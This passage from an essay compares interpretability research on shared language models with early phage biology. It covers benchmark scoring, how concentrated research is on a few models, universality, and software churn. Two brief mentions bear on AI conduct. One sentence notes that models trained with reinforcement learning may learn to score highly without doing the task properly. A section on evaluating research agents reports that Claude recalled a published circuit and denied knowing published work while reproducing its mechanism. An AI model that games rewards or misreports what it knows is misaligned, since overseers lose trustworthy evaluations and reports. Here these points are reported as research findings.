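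In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 more networks and found that both teams had described the neurons correctly. The four-by-four matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors, one per card. A neuron's number comes from applying a shuffle's matrix to one of these vectors and measuring the result along a fixed direction. The number is therefore a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and depends only on where one card goes, as Stander and colleagues had found. Neither team had worked out how the neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues found a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, all using the same direction.

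Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that could not fit the coset account. The results pointed the same way, so the original experiments had given the account only weak support. For a stronger test, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The more complete the explanation, the closer the guarantee should come to the true accuracy, which was 100%. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The combined account gave 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee visibly departed from the combined account, for example because some of the pairs were missing. A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, however, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their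 program may have treated it too strictly.

The combined account also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed earlier. The common one needs at least 25 neurons for a full set of pairs, and the rare one needs 100. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the two accounts as unified and extends the analysis to longer sequences.

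The disagreement over the networks came from what people measured, not from the material, as it did with the resistance and serum tests on T4. A third team discovered this about 20 months after the first paper, and half of the networks still lack a full explanation.

### Scoring methods against a common target

Results are easier to compare when researchers agree on what a method should find as well as on which model to study. For example, developers score automatic circuit-finding methods against the name-completion circuit. But that circuit is incomplete, so a method can score lower for finding something the circuit's discoverers missed. *MIB* partly avoids this problem by including a model trained to complete names through a known circuit.

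For ordinary models, the correct circuit is not known, so *MIB* scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. It fixes the models, the tasks and the contrasting input for each example. The four main tasks are name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. *MIB* includes the first two because researchers had studied them heavily, and the other two because they had not. GPT-2 small completes 92% of the names correctly but gets at most 10% right on any other task, so the benchmark uses it only for name completion.

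To score a circuit, *MIB* replaces everything outside it with activity from the contrasting input and calculates

f = (circuit's logit difference − empty circuit's) / (whole model's − empty circuit's).

Each method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. One measure averages f over the sizes, and higher is better. The other averages the distance between f and 1, so 0 is best. The two measures can rank circuits differently. For example, GPT-2 small has heads that lower the correct name's score, and leaving them out can improve a circuit on the first measure but make it worse on the second.

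These are the scores for name completion on the second measure:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Fast estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Fast estimate, refined in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

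The refined estimate did best on average across all tasks and both measures. Patching each connection in turn, the most direct method, did well in GPT-2 small but badly in Qwen, so testing only on GPT-2 small would not have revealed the problem. The method is so slow that *MIB* used fewer examples for it, which may explain the poor results. Patching connections one at a time may also miss those that matter only in combination.

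The measure gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. Circuits with less than a tenth of the connections therefore get only a tenth of the weight, although researchers usually want small circuits. Two methods with nearly equal scores could differ a good deal on these circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a workshop on interpreting language models turned the benchmark into a competition. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, and the organisers scored them on private test data with names and objects absent from the public data. The best entry on the first measure averaged four methods and scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the refined estimate. A score above 1 means the circuits favour the right name more strongly than the model does, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better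 explanation of the model. The best entry on the second measure discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

Another entry, which traced whole paths through the model, scored 0.02 on the second measure in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen. Arad and colleagues found no overall winner, and no team covered every combination of model and task. The competition showed that a common test works, but with so few entries it could do little to rank the methods.

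*MIB* also tests whether methods can find where a model stores a piece of information, such as a city's country. Methods trained with the right answers did best, while features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope did no better than the model's own dimensions. Ye and colleagues used SAEBench to test SAEs from these two sets and reached much the same conclusion, which is more convincing because two different tests support it.

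In the competition, one team raised the score for finding countries in Llama from 58% to 70% with a more flexible tool. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible tool can find information the model doesn't contain, so this gain needs more checks.

### How much the procedure changes the result

*MIB* also shows how much scores depend on what replaces the activity outside a circuit. On GPT-2 small, the fast estimate scored 0.03 when the search for circuits used activity from the contrasting sentence and 0.29 when it used average activity. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which always uses contrasting sentences and so favours circuits found that way. In Llama, the same change moved the score only from 0.01 to 0.04.

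Wang and colleagues used averages when they tested the name-completion circuit in 2022. Miller and colleagues also point out that the test kept or replaced whole heads, although the circuit consists of particular connections between heads. A head in the circuit could therefore still pass information along connections outside the circuit.

The contrasting input can change the task. If it replaces one of the names with a random name, the experiment finds components that favour "Mary" over the random name. These may not be all the components that produce "Mary".

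Results also depend on the measure of success. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which auditors check a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study reports that several components raise the probability of "urgent", but the effect largely disappears when the auditors compare the logits of "urgent" and "non urgent". Suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.40 to 0.50 and that of "non urgent" from 0.20 to 0.25, at the expense of unrelated words. The component matters if the measure is the probability of "urgent", but "urgent" is still twice as likely as "non urgent", so the logit difference hasn't changed.

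Finally, a researcher has to decide how faithful a circuit must be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one given adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the model. The table gives the number of connections each model needed for name completion:

| Faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
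|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a threshold of 70%, the ordinary model appears to have the smaller circuit, but at 95% it needs eight times as many connections as the other model. The paper discounts results below 85% because neither set of connections reproduces the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit. Excluding those results removes the reversal, but a researcher can still report anything from a tie to an eightfold difference, depending on the threshold.

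### Common software

Shared software standardises a more basic part of the procedure, how researchers read and change a model's activity. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, compares the two main approaches. The library TransformerLens rewrites each type of transformer in its own code so that the parts have the same names in every model, but someone has to adapt each new design by hand, and the rewritten model may give slightly different numbers from the original. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code, which keeps the model's exact behaviour but also the original names, so the layers are under "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in Llama.

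Relying on the original code is also risky because library updates can change its results. One update to Hugging Face's library changed the output of Llama and Qwen layers from a bundle of items to a single array. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code written to take the first item from the bundle could now take the first text in the batch instead, without an error message. Two laboratories could run the same script on the same weights and get different results because they had installed different versions of the library.

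Dumas's library, nnterp, adds a common set of names on top of NNsight for more than 50 models. When a user loads a model, nnterp also checks that the outputs have the expected shape and that interventions change the result. These checks detected the bug on the day the update came out, though Dumas warns that they can miss subtler errors.

A common library makes it easier to repeat an experiment on another model, but researchers still have to choose the contrasting sentence, the measure and the threshold. In that respect, the library is more like shared equipment, such as a standard plate and pipette, than a shared protocol, such as a standard one-step growth experiment.

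### A proposal for audits

Lan and colleagues open their June 2026 paper with the dispute over group multiplication. They argue that outsiders can't rely on interpretability in medicine or finance if two peer-reviewed papers can contradict each other until a third reconciles them. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. Such material is easy to miss. For example, a researcher retested the name-completion circuit with another method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a comment on a blog post.

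Lan and colleagues give examples of guidelines the field could adopt. One is to declare reference models that are practical to inspect. Others would require version control for published checkpoints, settings and training logs, and standard documentation of each model's data, training procedure, seeds and architecture. Pythia already meets most of these requirements, but GPT-2 small does not.

Lan and colleagues warn against treating guidelines as "definitive checklists of correctness", because a study that passes every item can still be wrong. The imagined heart attack study, for example, had realistic contrasting texts, proper baselines and results that the auditors could reproduce, and it failed only on its measure. Lan and colleagues therefore want minimal rules that people can revise. They cite the MIAME standard in biology, which lists what scientists must report about a microarray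 experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by arguing that early drafts would bring disagreements into the open, and that general techniques such as activation patching will outlast particular tools. This is a reasonable case for rules about reporting, which take little effort to follow and don't restrict anyone's choice of method. It is weaker for rules about how to run experiments, given how much researchers still disagree about what to measure. The platform also depends on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still described the field's standards as evolving and proposed its own evaluation framework.

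### What interpretability has standardised

Interpretability researchers have standardised the models they study more than their instruments or procedures. Everyone who downloads the same version of GPT-2 small has the same weights, whereas phage laboratories had to keep their own stocks of viruses and bacteria. Instruments are partly standard, since many researchers use the same libraries and released SAEs, though not always the same files. Procedures are standard mainly within benchmarks such as *MIB*, and anyone publishing a circuit elsewhere can choose their own.

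The 1944 agreement apparently didn't fix a procedure either, and phage workers learned a common one largely through teaching. Online courses and tutorials could spread a common procedure in interpretability too, but teaching alone can't supply a clear definition of what is being measured. Phage workers had a clear definition of burst size before they settled on common viruses, because the one-step growth experiment was already five years old. If someone forgot to account for the loose phages, others could find and correct the error.

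Interpretability researchers settled on common models first and are still working out what to measure in them. If one team reports a circuit of 1,000 connections and another reports 16,000, both may have measured correctly. The simplest improvement would be to publish the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size, as *MIB* requires of its entrants, along with the contrasting inputs. Other researchers could then compare circuits at any threshold.

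## What is lost when most results come from a few models

Teams that study the same model can check one another's work, but they may also all report the same quirk. In a monoculture, most results come from one or a few objects, and researchers mistake the quirks of those objects for general facts. How far this has happened in interpretability depends on how concentrated the research is and how well results carry over to other models.

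### How concentrated the research is

The best count comes from research on syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. For *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) searched Google Scholar for studies of what transformers know about syntax, and followed the references and citations of six earlier reviews. They found 636 candidates and dropped those that had no experiments, didn't test syntax or used other kinds of network. The remaining 337 articles, all of which appeared by the end of July 2025, contained 3,074 separate results.

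BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) accounted for 62%. The last two figures overlap a good deal because RoBERTa and the multilingual model are variants of BERT.

Graichen and colleagues think BERT dominates because it came out early, performed well and suited many research questions. They also see researchers using a wider range of models now. The number of papers peaked in 2022, and more recent work has mostly used models like GPT-2 that process text only from left to right. The 30% figure covers about seven years of research, so it probably overstates BERT's current share.

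The choice of BERT matters because it can use the words on both sides of a gap, which GPT-2 can't. Only 13% of the studies covered both types of model. English was the only language studied in 69% of the articles. Of the 140 studies that looked at internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. If many of them examined the same few models, though, their results are not independent confirmations. Graichen and colleagues warn that the narrow choice of models and languages severely limits how general the conclusions can be.

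Nobody seems to have made a similar count for papers on circuits or SAEs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* estimates that the vast majority of work has covered image networks, BERT-type models and GPT-type models. These three families are loosely defined, since most current chat models could count as GPT-type. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes most current work as tailored to one fixed task and model.

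A small sample also suggests, but only weakly, that research is concentrated on a few models. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) needed published circuits whose parts researchers had already described and grouped. Of the six analyses they used, three were of GPT-2 small, one was of a larger GPT-2, one was of Pythia-160M and one was of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They chose these as test cases rather than as a survey of the field. Research on SAEs can reuse both models and trained SAEs. For example, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) tests a new design on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, starting from SAEs that others had released.

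### Why phage results carried over

Phage researchers had two good reasons to expect a result to hold elsewhere. The first was common descent, since T2, T4 and T6 are so closely related that a finding about one was likely to hold for the others. The second was shared biochemistry. A phage uses the bacterium's machinery to make its proteins, so its genes must be read in the same way as the bacterium's, and other living things have much the same machinery. When Crick, Brenner and their colleagues found with T4 that the genetic code is read three bases at a time, they had reason to expect the same in animals, even though animals differ greatly from viruses.

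Researchers can't discover a behavior by studying only phages that lack it. All seven T phages destroy the cells they infect, so researchers who studied only these could not observe dormant infections, in which the phage's DNA stays inside a living bacterium and is passed on when the bacterium divides. A few cells in such a culture release phages, but the rest are immune, so an observer needs a second, sensitive strain to detect the phages.

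The French microbiologist André Lwoff met Delbrück's group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946, but he studied dormancy in a different bacterium, *Bacillus megaterium*. In 1950 he and his colleagues exposed a culture to ultraviolet light, and the cells burst together, each releasing hundreds of phages. *Lysogenic Induction* recounts that researchers soon found a dormant phage, lambda, in *E. coli* K-12 and could activate it with ultraviolet light too. *Disarm The Bacteria* gives an estimate that 46% of bacteria carry a dormant phage.

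T1 is a disputed exception among the seven. In 2019, *Quorum Sensing and Metabolic State of the Host Control Lysogeny-Lysis Switch* described a phage 99.86% identical to T1 that seemed to live stably in one strain of *E. coli*. Jobling (2021), in *Lysogeny of Escherichia coli by the Obligately Lytic Bacteriophage T1*, suspected contamination because sequencing the supposed host had turned up no T1 DNA. Laganenka and Sourjik (2021), in *Reply to Jobling*, answered that chemical marks on T1's DNA can interfere with sequencing, and that every colony still tested positive after 28 rounds of purification. Even if they are right, someone who studied T1 only in the standard host would not have seen it live stably in a bacterium.

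### What stands in for common descent

Interpretability researchers cannot appeal to common descent. They rely instead on the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, argue that if it were false, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because each network could have its own way of doing every task. This goes too far, because circuits might still be shared within a family of models, if not between families, and automatic tools could make it practical to study each important model separately. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues concluded more mildly that, if the hypothesis is false, researchers might do better to build such tools or to work directly on the models they care about. They also noted that nobody had measured how serious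 a weakness it is to study only one model.

The hypothesis combines three appeals, to architecture, data and training pressure, and each can fail.

Similar architecture is the easiest to check. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5. Both are transformers, but they differ in a detail of their attention heads. A head uses "keys" to decide where to look and "values" to determine what information it brings back. In Pythia every head has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share them, which saves memory. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance:

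| Task | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers probably exaggerate the difference. Disabling a shared set of values affects the whole group of heads, so one step in Qwen may do as much damage as six or seven in Pythia. That could explain the gap for repeated patterns, though not the one for facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for names and facts was in the first layer, and disabling it may simply garble the text for every later layer. Venkatesh's controls disabled heads in other layers, so they don't rule this out. The two families also answered questions about different facts, in different formats.

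Venkatesh attributes the difference between Pythia and Qwen to Qwen's shared keys and values, but acknowledges that the models also differ in training data, vocabulary and training recipe. Whatever the cause, a researcher who expected widely spread circuits because of Pythia would have been wrong about Qwen. GPT-2 small and Pythia do not share keys and values, though most large models now in use do in some way, according to Venkatesh.

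A bigger change in architecture can undermine the method as well as the result. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each feed-forward block consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that activation patching in one layer can change which experts are selected in later layers. If the model's answer changes, the patched activity may have carried the relevant information, or it may just have sent tokens through different experts. This problem doesn't arise in GPT-2 small, so researchers couldn't have learned to deal with it by studying that model.

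The prospects are better for some designs that aren't transformers. Mamba, for example, passes information along in a running state instead of using attention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites studies in which methods for locating facts and analysing name completion also worked on models of this general type. Even when a method transfers, however, it may find a different mechanism.

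The language of the text makes a measurable difference to accuracy. Graichen and colleagues analysed accuracy scores from 76 studies of 113 languages and placed each language on a scale of how much digital material and software it has. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with each step up the scale, after allowing for the type of syntax and model tested. So even if English results describe English-trained models well, they are an uncertain guide to how a model handles a language it has seen little of.

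Training pressure is the most convincing of the three appeals when a task leaves few options. Any model that predicts English well has to tell singular from plural. But the pressure acts on the model's output, which several internal arrangements may produce. For example, GPT-2 small and related models complete names almost equally well with different numbers of attention heads.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

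GPT-2 small and Pythia were trained only to predict the next token. Developers of current chat models usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model trained this way may learn to get a high score without doing the task properly. GPT-2 small had no such training, so researchers can't use it to find out how a model learns this behavior or which parts of the model produce it.

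Researchers can train a habit into a model, but then they have chosen the outcome in advance. Olmo 3's checkpoints from later training are more useful, but because there is only one base model of each size, a surprising result could be peculiar to one training run.

The small reference models also can't do long reasoning. The name-completion circuit explains the prediction of one word, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model chooses the wrong formula in its second line and gives the wrong answer forty lines later, a circuit for the final token might show only that the model copied the number from the line above. To explain the mistake, researchers would have to trace it back through the text to the second line and then find out what happened inside the model there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic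 Interpretability* notes that most research still studies the prediction of one token at a time.

Some mechanisms found in small models may also exist in large ones. For example, a large model working through a problem has to copy numbers and names from earlier lines, and it may do so with attention heads like those in GPT-2 small. But that has to be tested in the large model, and it would not explain how the model selects its next step.

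### An AI researcher that already knew the answer

Concentration also makes it harder to test AI systems that do interpretability research. The natural test is to give the system a circuit that people have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. There are few such circuits, and the best-known one appears throughout the literature that language models learn from.

Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For each of the six published circuits, the agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the components. It had to work out what each component does by patching activity, looking at attention, and checking which words its output favours. The agent ran an average of about 14 experiments per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged how well the descriptions matched the published ones.

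The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude answered once from a fixed batch of results. Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the name-completion circuit, with no experiments and no web access. It listed the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads by layer and number, and described what each group does. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

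Claude's recognition of the task was easy to miss because Claude had not mentioned it during the experiments, used different terms from the original study in most of its descriptions, and made mistakes even though it had in effect seen the answers. On the Llama circuit, Claude denied knowing the published work but still guessed a mechanism much like the one the researchers had reported. An agent can therefore score well partly because people have studied a few rather predictable tasks.

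To see how much of the performance came from memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They shuffled the results of each experiment and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the agent saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only noise. If it had been reciting from memory, the noise should have made little difference. Accuracy hardly fell up to α = 0.7, but above that both systems became much worse, so memory can't explain all of their performance.

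The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head's real output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word. At α = 0.6, "Mary" still has about 0.36 and the random word 0.54. Over ten prompts, the random word changes while the correct name keeps appearing, so a careful reader could still see the pattern. The experiment can't show whether Claude did that or filled the gaps from memory.

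The published answers also have faults. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. When the team checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could have lost marks.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. They measured the effect of exchanging weights for every pair of heads in a circuit, then checked whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping of the name-completion heads scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The published groups for another GPT-2 circuit scored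 only 0.02, so either the measure or that grouping is poor. But researchers can use this kind of test on a model that nobody has written about, where there is no published answer to memorise.

### The case for studying a few models closely

The simplest argument for concentrating on a few models is that it costs less. The experiments in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* ran on one consumer graphics card, which was possible because the models were small and other people had already trained the sparse autoencoders. If every paper had to cover ten large models, most university groups and independent researchers could not take part.

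A better argument for concentrating on a few models is that researchers can study them in depth. Researchers know the name-completion circuit well because several teams have studied it with different methods. Makelov and colleagues could identify a misleading form of patching only because they knew from earlier work what to expect, which they would not have known if researchers had studied a hundred models once each.

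But concentrating on a model does not guarantee depth. Graichen and colleagues found more than 80 methods in the 140 studies of mechanisms they examined. When they sorted the studies by method and type of syntax, the groups were too small and too varied to combine. Much of this work used the same few models, yet it did not produce a detailed account of how any of them handles syntax. The argument from depth applies when researchers return to the same question about the same model, as they have with name completion.

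### Twenty-five BERTs and other remedies

*The MultiBERTs* was an early attempt to keep the advantages of a shared model while reducing the risk. Its makers at Google distinguish an artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, mostly using a few released checkpoints, so readers could not tell which findings were due to BERT's design and which to a particular training run.

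The team trained BERT 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of training text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Anyone can download the trained models, so researchers don't have to train their own, and different studies can still use the same models.

The benefit is easiest to see in the error of an average score, which is roughly

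error² ≈ (variance between seeds / number of seeds) + (variance between test examples / number of examples).

With one model, a researcher can reduce the error from the choice of test examples by adding more of them, but can't reduce or even estimate the error from the choice of seed. If scores typically differ by 2 points from seed to seed, a result from one run is uncertain by about 2 points, however long the test is. Averaging 25 runs reduces this to 0.4 points. To estimate the total error, the team repeatedly draws random samples of both seeds and test examples, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average varies.

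On most tests, the original BERT fell within the range of the 25 new models. It did better than all of them at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and worse than all of them on one test of answering questions about a passage. These differences may be due to chance, or to the team having to reconstruct the original training data and changing some settings. Either way, someone who tested only the original could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how BERT models in general perform on those two tasks.

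Researchers can use extra seeds, which now also exist for GPT-2 and Pythia, to check whether a finding is specific to one training run. But all 25 BERTs share a design and a training recipe, so they can't show whether the finding holds for other kinds of model. Trott has proposed a framework for judging which findings should carry over from one model to another, but has tested it only on Pythia models.

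The other remedy is to repeat a study on a different family, which has become much easier. *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers software that runs the same circuit search on GPT-2 small, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi-2. A search with 256 examples took between 86 seconds and about six minutes, and no family needed special adjustments. But the largest of these models has 2.8 billion parameters, and all six are transformers that one popular library supports.

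Repeating somebody else's study can take a lot of work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce a result from GPT-2 small and Pythia and extend it to Llama 3.1. The original code was public but scattered over several versions, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they would run.

Some researchers now test a finding on several models in the paper that first reports it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers ten models, from GPT-2 small to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, with up to five SAE seeds for each. Four of the ten are Pythia models, which are weaker evidence that a finding generalizes than four unrelated models would be.

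Venkatesh recommends that people who develop interpretability tools compare model families, not just model sizes. Phage research supports this advice. T2 and T6 are relatives of T4, so a laboratory that confirmed a T4 result in them had learned little about other kinds of phage. By studying lambda, which was outside the set, the laboratory could observe a kind of infection that it would never see in more relatives of T4.

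## How quickly reference models are superseded, compared with the phages

Laboratories still work with T4 more than 80 years after Delbrück chose it, but most researchers would already call GPT-2 small outdated after only seven years. A shared object can stop being useful because it changes, because researchers can no longer get it or run it, or because it no longer resembles what they want to understand. Language models are less likely than phages to change, but much more likely to stop resembling what researchers want to understand.

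### Phages sealed in 1972

The Adelaide phages that Subedi and Barr tested had been stored in sealed glass ampoules at about 4°C since 1972. The set had no T5, and the T1 ampoule was left unopened, so they tried to revive the other five. Each millilitre had originally held between 1 and 5 billion live particles. According to *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, T2 and T4 had only three or four per millilitre after 48 years, roughly one survivor in a billion. T6 still had tens of thousands or more. T3 and T7 were dead, and mixing whole vials with fresh bacteria overnight revived neither.

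A few survivors are enough, because each can infect a cell and start a new stock, but a laboratory can't count on having any. Subedi and Barr suspect that the even-numbered T phages keep better than the odd-numbered ones. Huang, Khan Mirzaei and Deng (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of long-term preservation methods for morphologically distinct bacteriophages*, found nearly the opposite over two years, with T4 surviving worst overall of the four phages they stored and T7 fairly stable in most conditions. Small differences in storage had large effects. In a salt buffer at 4°C, a T4 stock that started at 1 billion particles per millilitre kept at least about a third of them, while one that started at 100 million kept about one in 800,000. The Adelaide results may therefore depend as much on how the vials were prepared as on the phages.

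Laboratories avoid these losses by growing fresh stocks, but the phages can mutate in each round of growth. To see how many mutations had built up, Subedi and Barr compared the 1972 T4 with two lines in current use, one from Barr's laboratory in Melbourne and one from a laboratory in Washington, DC, that had received it from Doermann before 1990. The Melbourne line differed from the 1972 stock at 8 sites and the Washington line at 13, in a genome of about 169,000 base pairs.

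Several of these mutations were in essential genes, but the three lines behaved alike. They had the same latent period and burst size, killed bacteria at the same rate and infected the same 6 of 11 *E. coli* strains. This is reassuring for ordinary laboratory use, though the similarity may be partly luck. One mutation in the Washington line changed the fibre protein that recognises the host. Other researchers had found that mutations near the tip of this protein can let the phage infect new strains, but this one was further back.

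All three lines differed from the standard T4 sequence in the public database at 172 to 175 sites. Three separately kept stocks are unlikely to have picked up nearly the same changes, so Subedi and Barr attribute the differences to errors in the database entry, which was produced with older sequencing methods. They propose the 1972 stock as the new reference. They also cite a 1979 comparison that found some laboratories' T3 and T7 stocks were different strains.

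Model weights have neither problem. A copy of GPT-2 small is identical to the original, and anyone can confirm this by comparing a short fingerprint computed from each file. In this respect a model is much more stable than a phage. Models can still be mislabeled, as some were on the Pythia download pages until February 2026.

### Keeping an old model usable

Anyone who wants to work with T4 can order it. Huang and colleagues bought their phages and bacteria from an American and a German collection. They grew T4 and T7 on strain ATCC 11303, and Subedi and Barr, in Australia, used a strain B with the same catalogue number. Growing the phage takes little besides broth, agar and an incubator.

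Using a model's weights takes software, which changes much faster than the broth used in phage work. In the TransformerLens library, for example, support for new models lagged behind their release because someone had to adapt each new design by hand. Larson (2026) announced a different approach in *TransformerLens 3.0*, which wraps the original Hugging Face code and works with about 9,000 models. Larson had become the main maintainer only two months earlier, when the previous one stepped back.

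Old scripts mostly still run because a layer translates the old names into new ones. But in the next major version, Larson plans to remove short names such as "gpt2" and the old way of loading models, and may also drop the translation layer. A tutorial from 2023 could then stop working even though the weights it uses haven't changed.

The upgrade can also change the numbers. By default, the old loader adjusted a model's weights in ways that make its parts easier to compare but leave its predictions the same. The instructions for TransformerLens explain that the new loader leaves the weights as they are unless the user asks for the old treatment. One of the old adjustments subtracted a constant c from all the logits at a position. If z is a token's logit, its probability is

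e^(z − c) / sum of e^(z′ − c) over all tokens = e^z / sum of e^z′ over all tokens,

because c cancels. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 12 and "John" 9, and the loader subtracts 10 from both. They become 2 and −1. The difference is still 3, so a study that reports logit differences gets the same result from either loader, but one that reports the logit for "Mary" alone does not. Other adjustments alter the vectors inside the model. An SAE trained on the adjusted vectors could give misleading results on the unadjusted ones.

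The software used to run the models is changing too. Version 5 of Hugging Face's transformers library was its first major release in five years and removed many old features. According to the release notes, *transformers 5.0.0*, smaller updates will now come every week instead of every five weeks. New models will reach the library sooner, but old code will have more chances to break silently, as some did after the earlier change to Llama and Qwen outputs. Researchers can guard against this by recording the exact version of every library they used, though someone eventually has to get those old versions running on new machines.

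Anyone who has downloaded GPT-2 small can keep using it, but a company can switch off a model that runs only on its servers. *New ARENA material*, a February 2026 announcement from a free course in AI safety, promises to spare learners problems such as broken imports, old library versions and experiments on hosted models that the provider no longer supports.

Licences can restrict what researchers do with a copy of a model. Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, but it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open licence. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, this removed the uncertainty over how to interpret the earlier terms. The change matters most to people who want to publish altered versions of a model, such as one with a planted behaviour.

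Training data can be missing even when a model's weights have been preserved, as with GPT-2 and BERT. Researchers can still run both models, but they can't trace a behaviour back to the exact passages that caused it.

### Recommended models from 2023 to 2026

The advice experienced researchers give newcomers is a rough guide to which models the field considers worth studying. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has published such advice for several years, including a list of projects from early 2025, *MATS applications + research directions I'm currently excited about*, and a description of his research stream in MATS's *Summer 2026* programme, which pairs new researchers with mentors. The last row of the table shows some of the models that have SAEs listed on Neuronpedia.

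| Date | Source | Models |
|---|---|---|
| About 2023 | Nanda's advice to beginners | GPT-2 small for exercises; nothing above 6 or 7 billion parameters |
| Early 2025 | Nanda's list of projects | Small reasoning models, such as a Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters |
| September 2025 | Nanda's updated guide | Qwen3 by default; Gemma 3 or Llama 3.3 if reasoning isn't needed |
| Summer 2026 | Nanda's MATS stream | "Today's models", with none named |
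| 2026 | Neuronpedia | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss |

Nanda chose Qwen3 partly because it comes in many sizes and can answer with or without written reasoning. Most versions also use all their weights for every token, unlike mixtures of experts, which are larger and more awkward to study. Qwen3 did not stay current for long. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates the release of Qwen 3.5 to 15 February 2026, five months after Nanda's guide. In August the Qwen team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Willison (2026) describes as an early preview of the Qwen4 design and a mixture of experts with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active at a time.

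A new release doesn't automatically become the default. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* says that people have built many research methods and datasets around Qwen, and that any other family will need time to catch up. Newer Qwen models may also struggle to replace older ones. A commentary from spring 2026, reposted by PodRocket, reports that Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 had been hard to use in much research on later training, partly because of their architecture and the available software. Epstein and Edgar's mutants similarly kept laboratories working on T4, but they stayed useful for decades, while tools for Qwen3 may be useful for only a few years.

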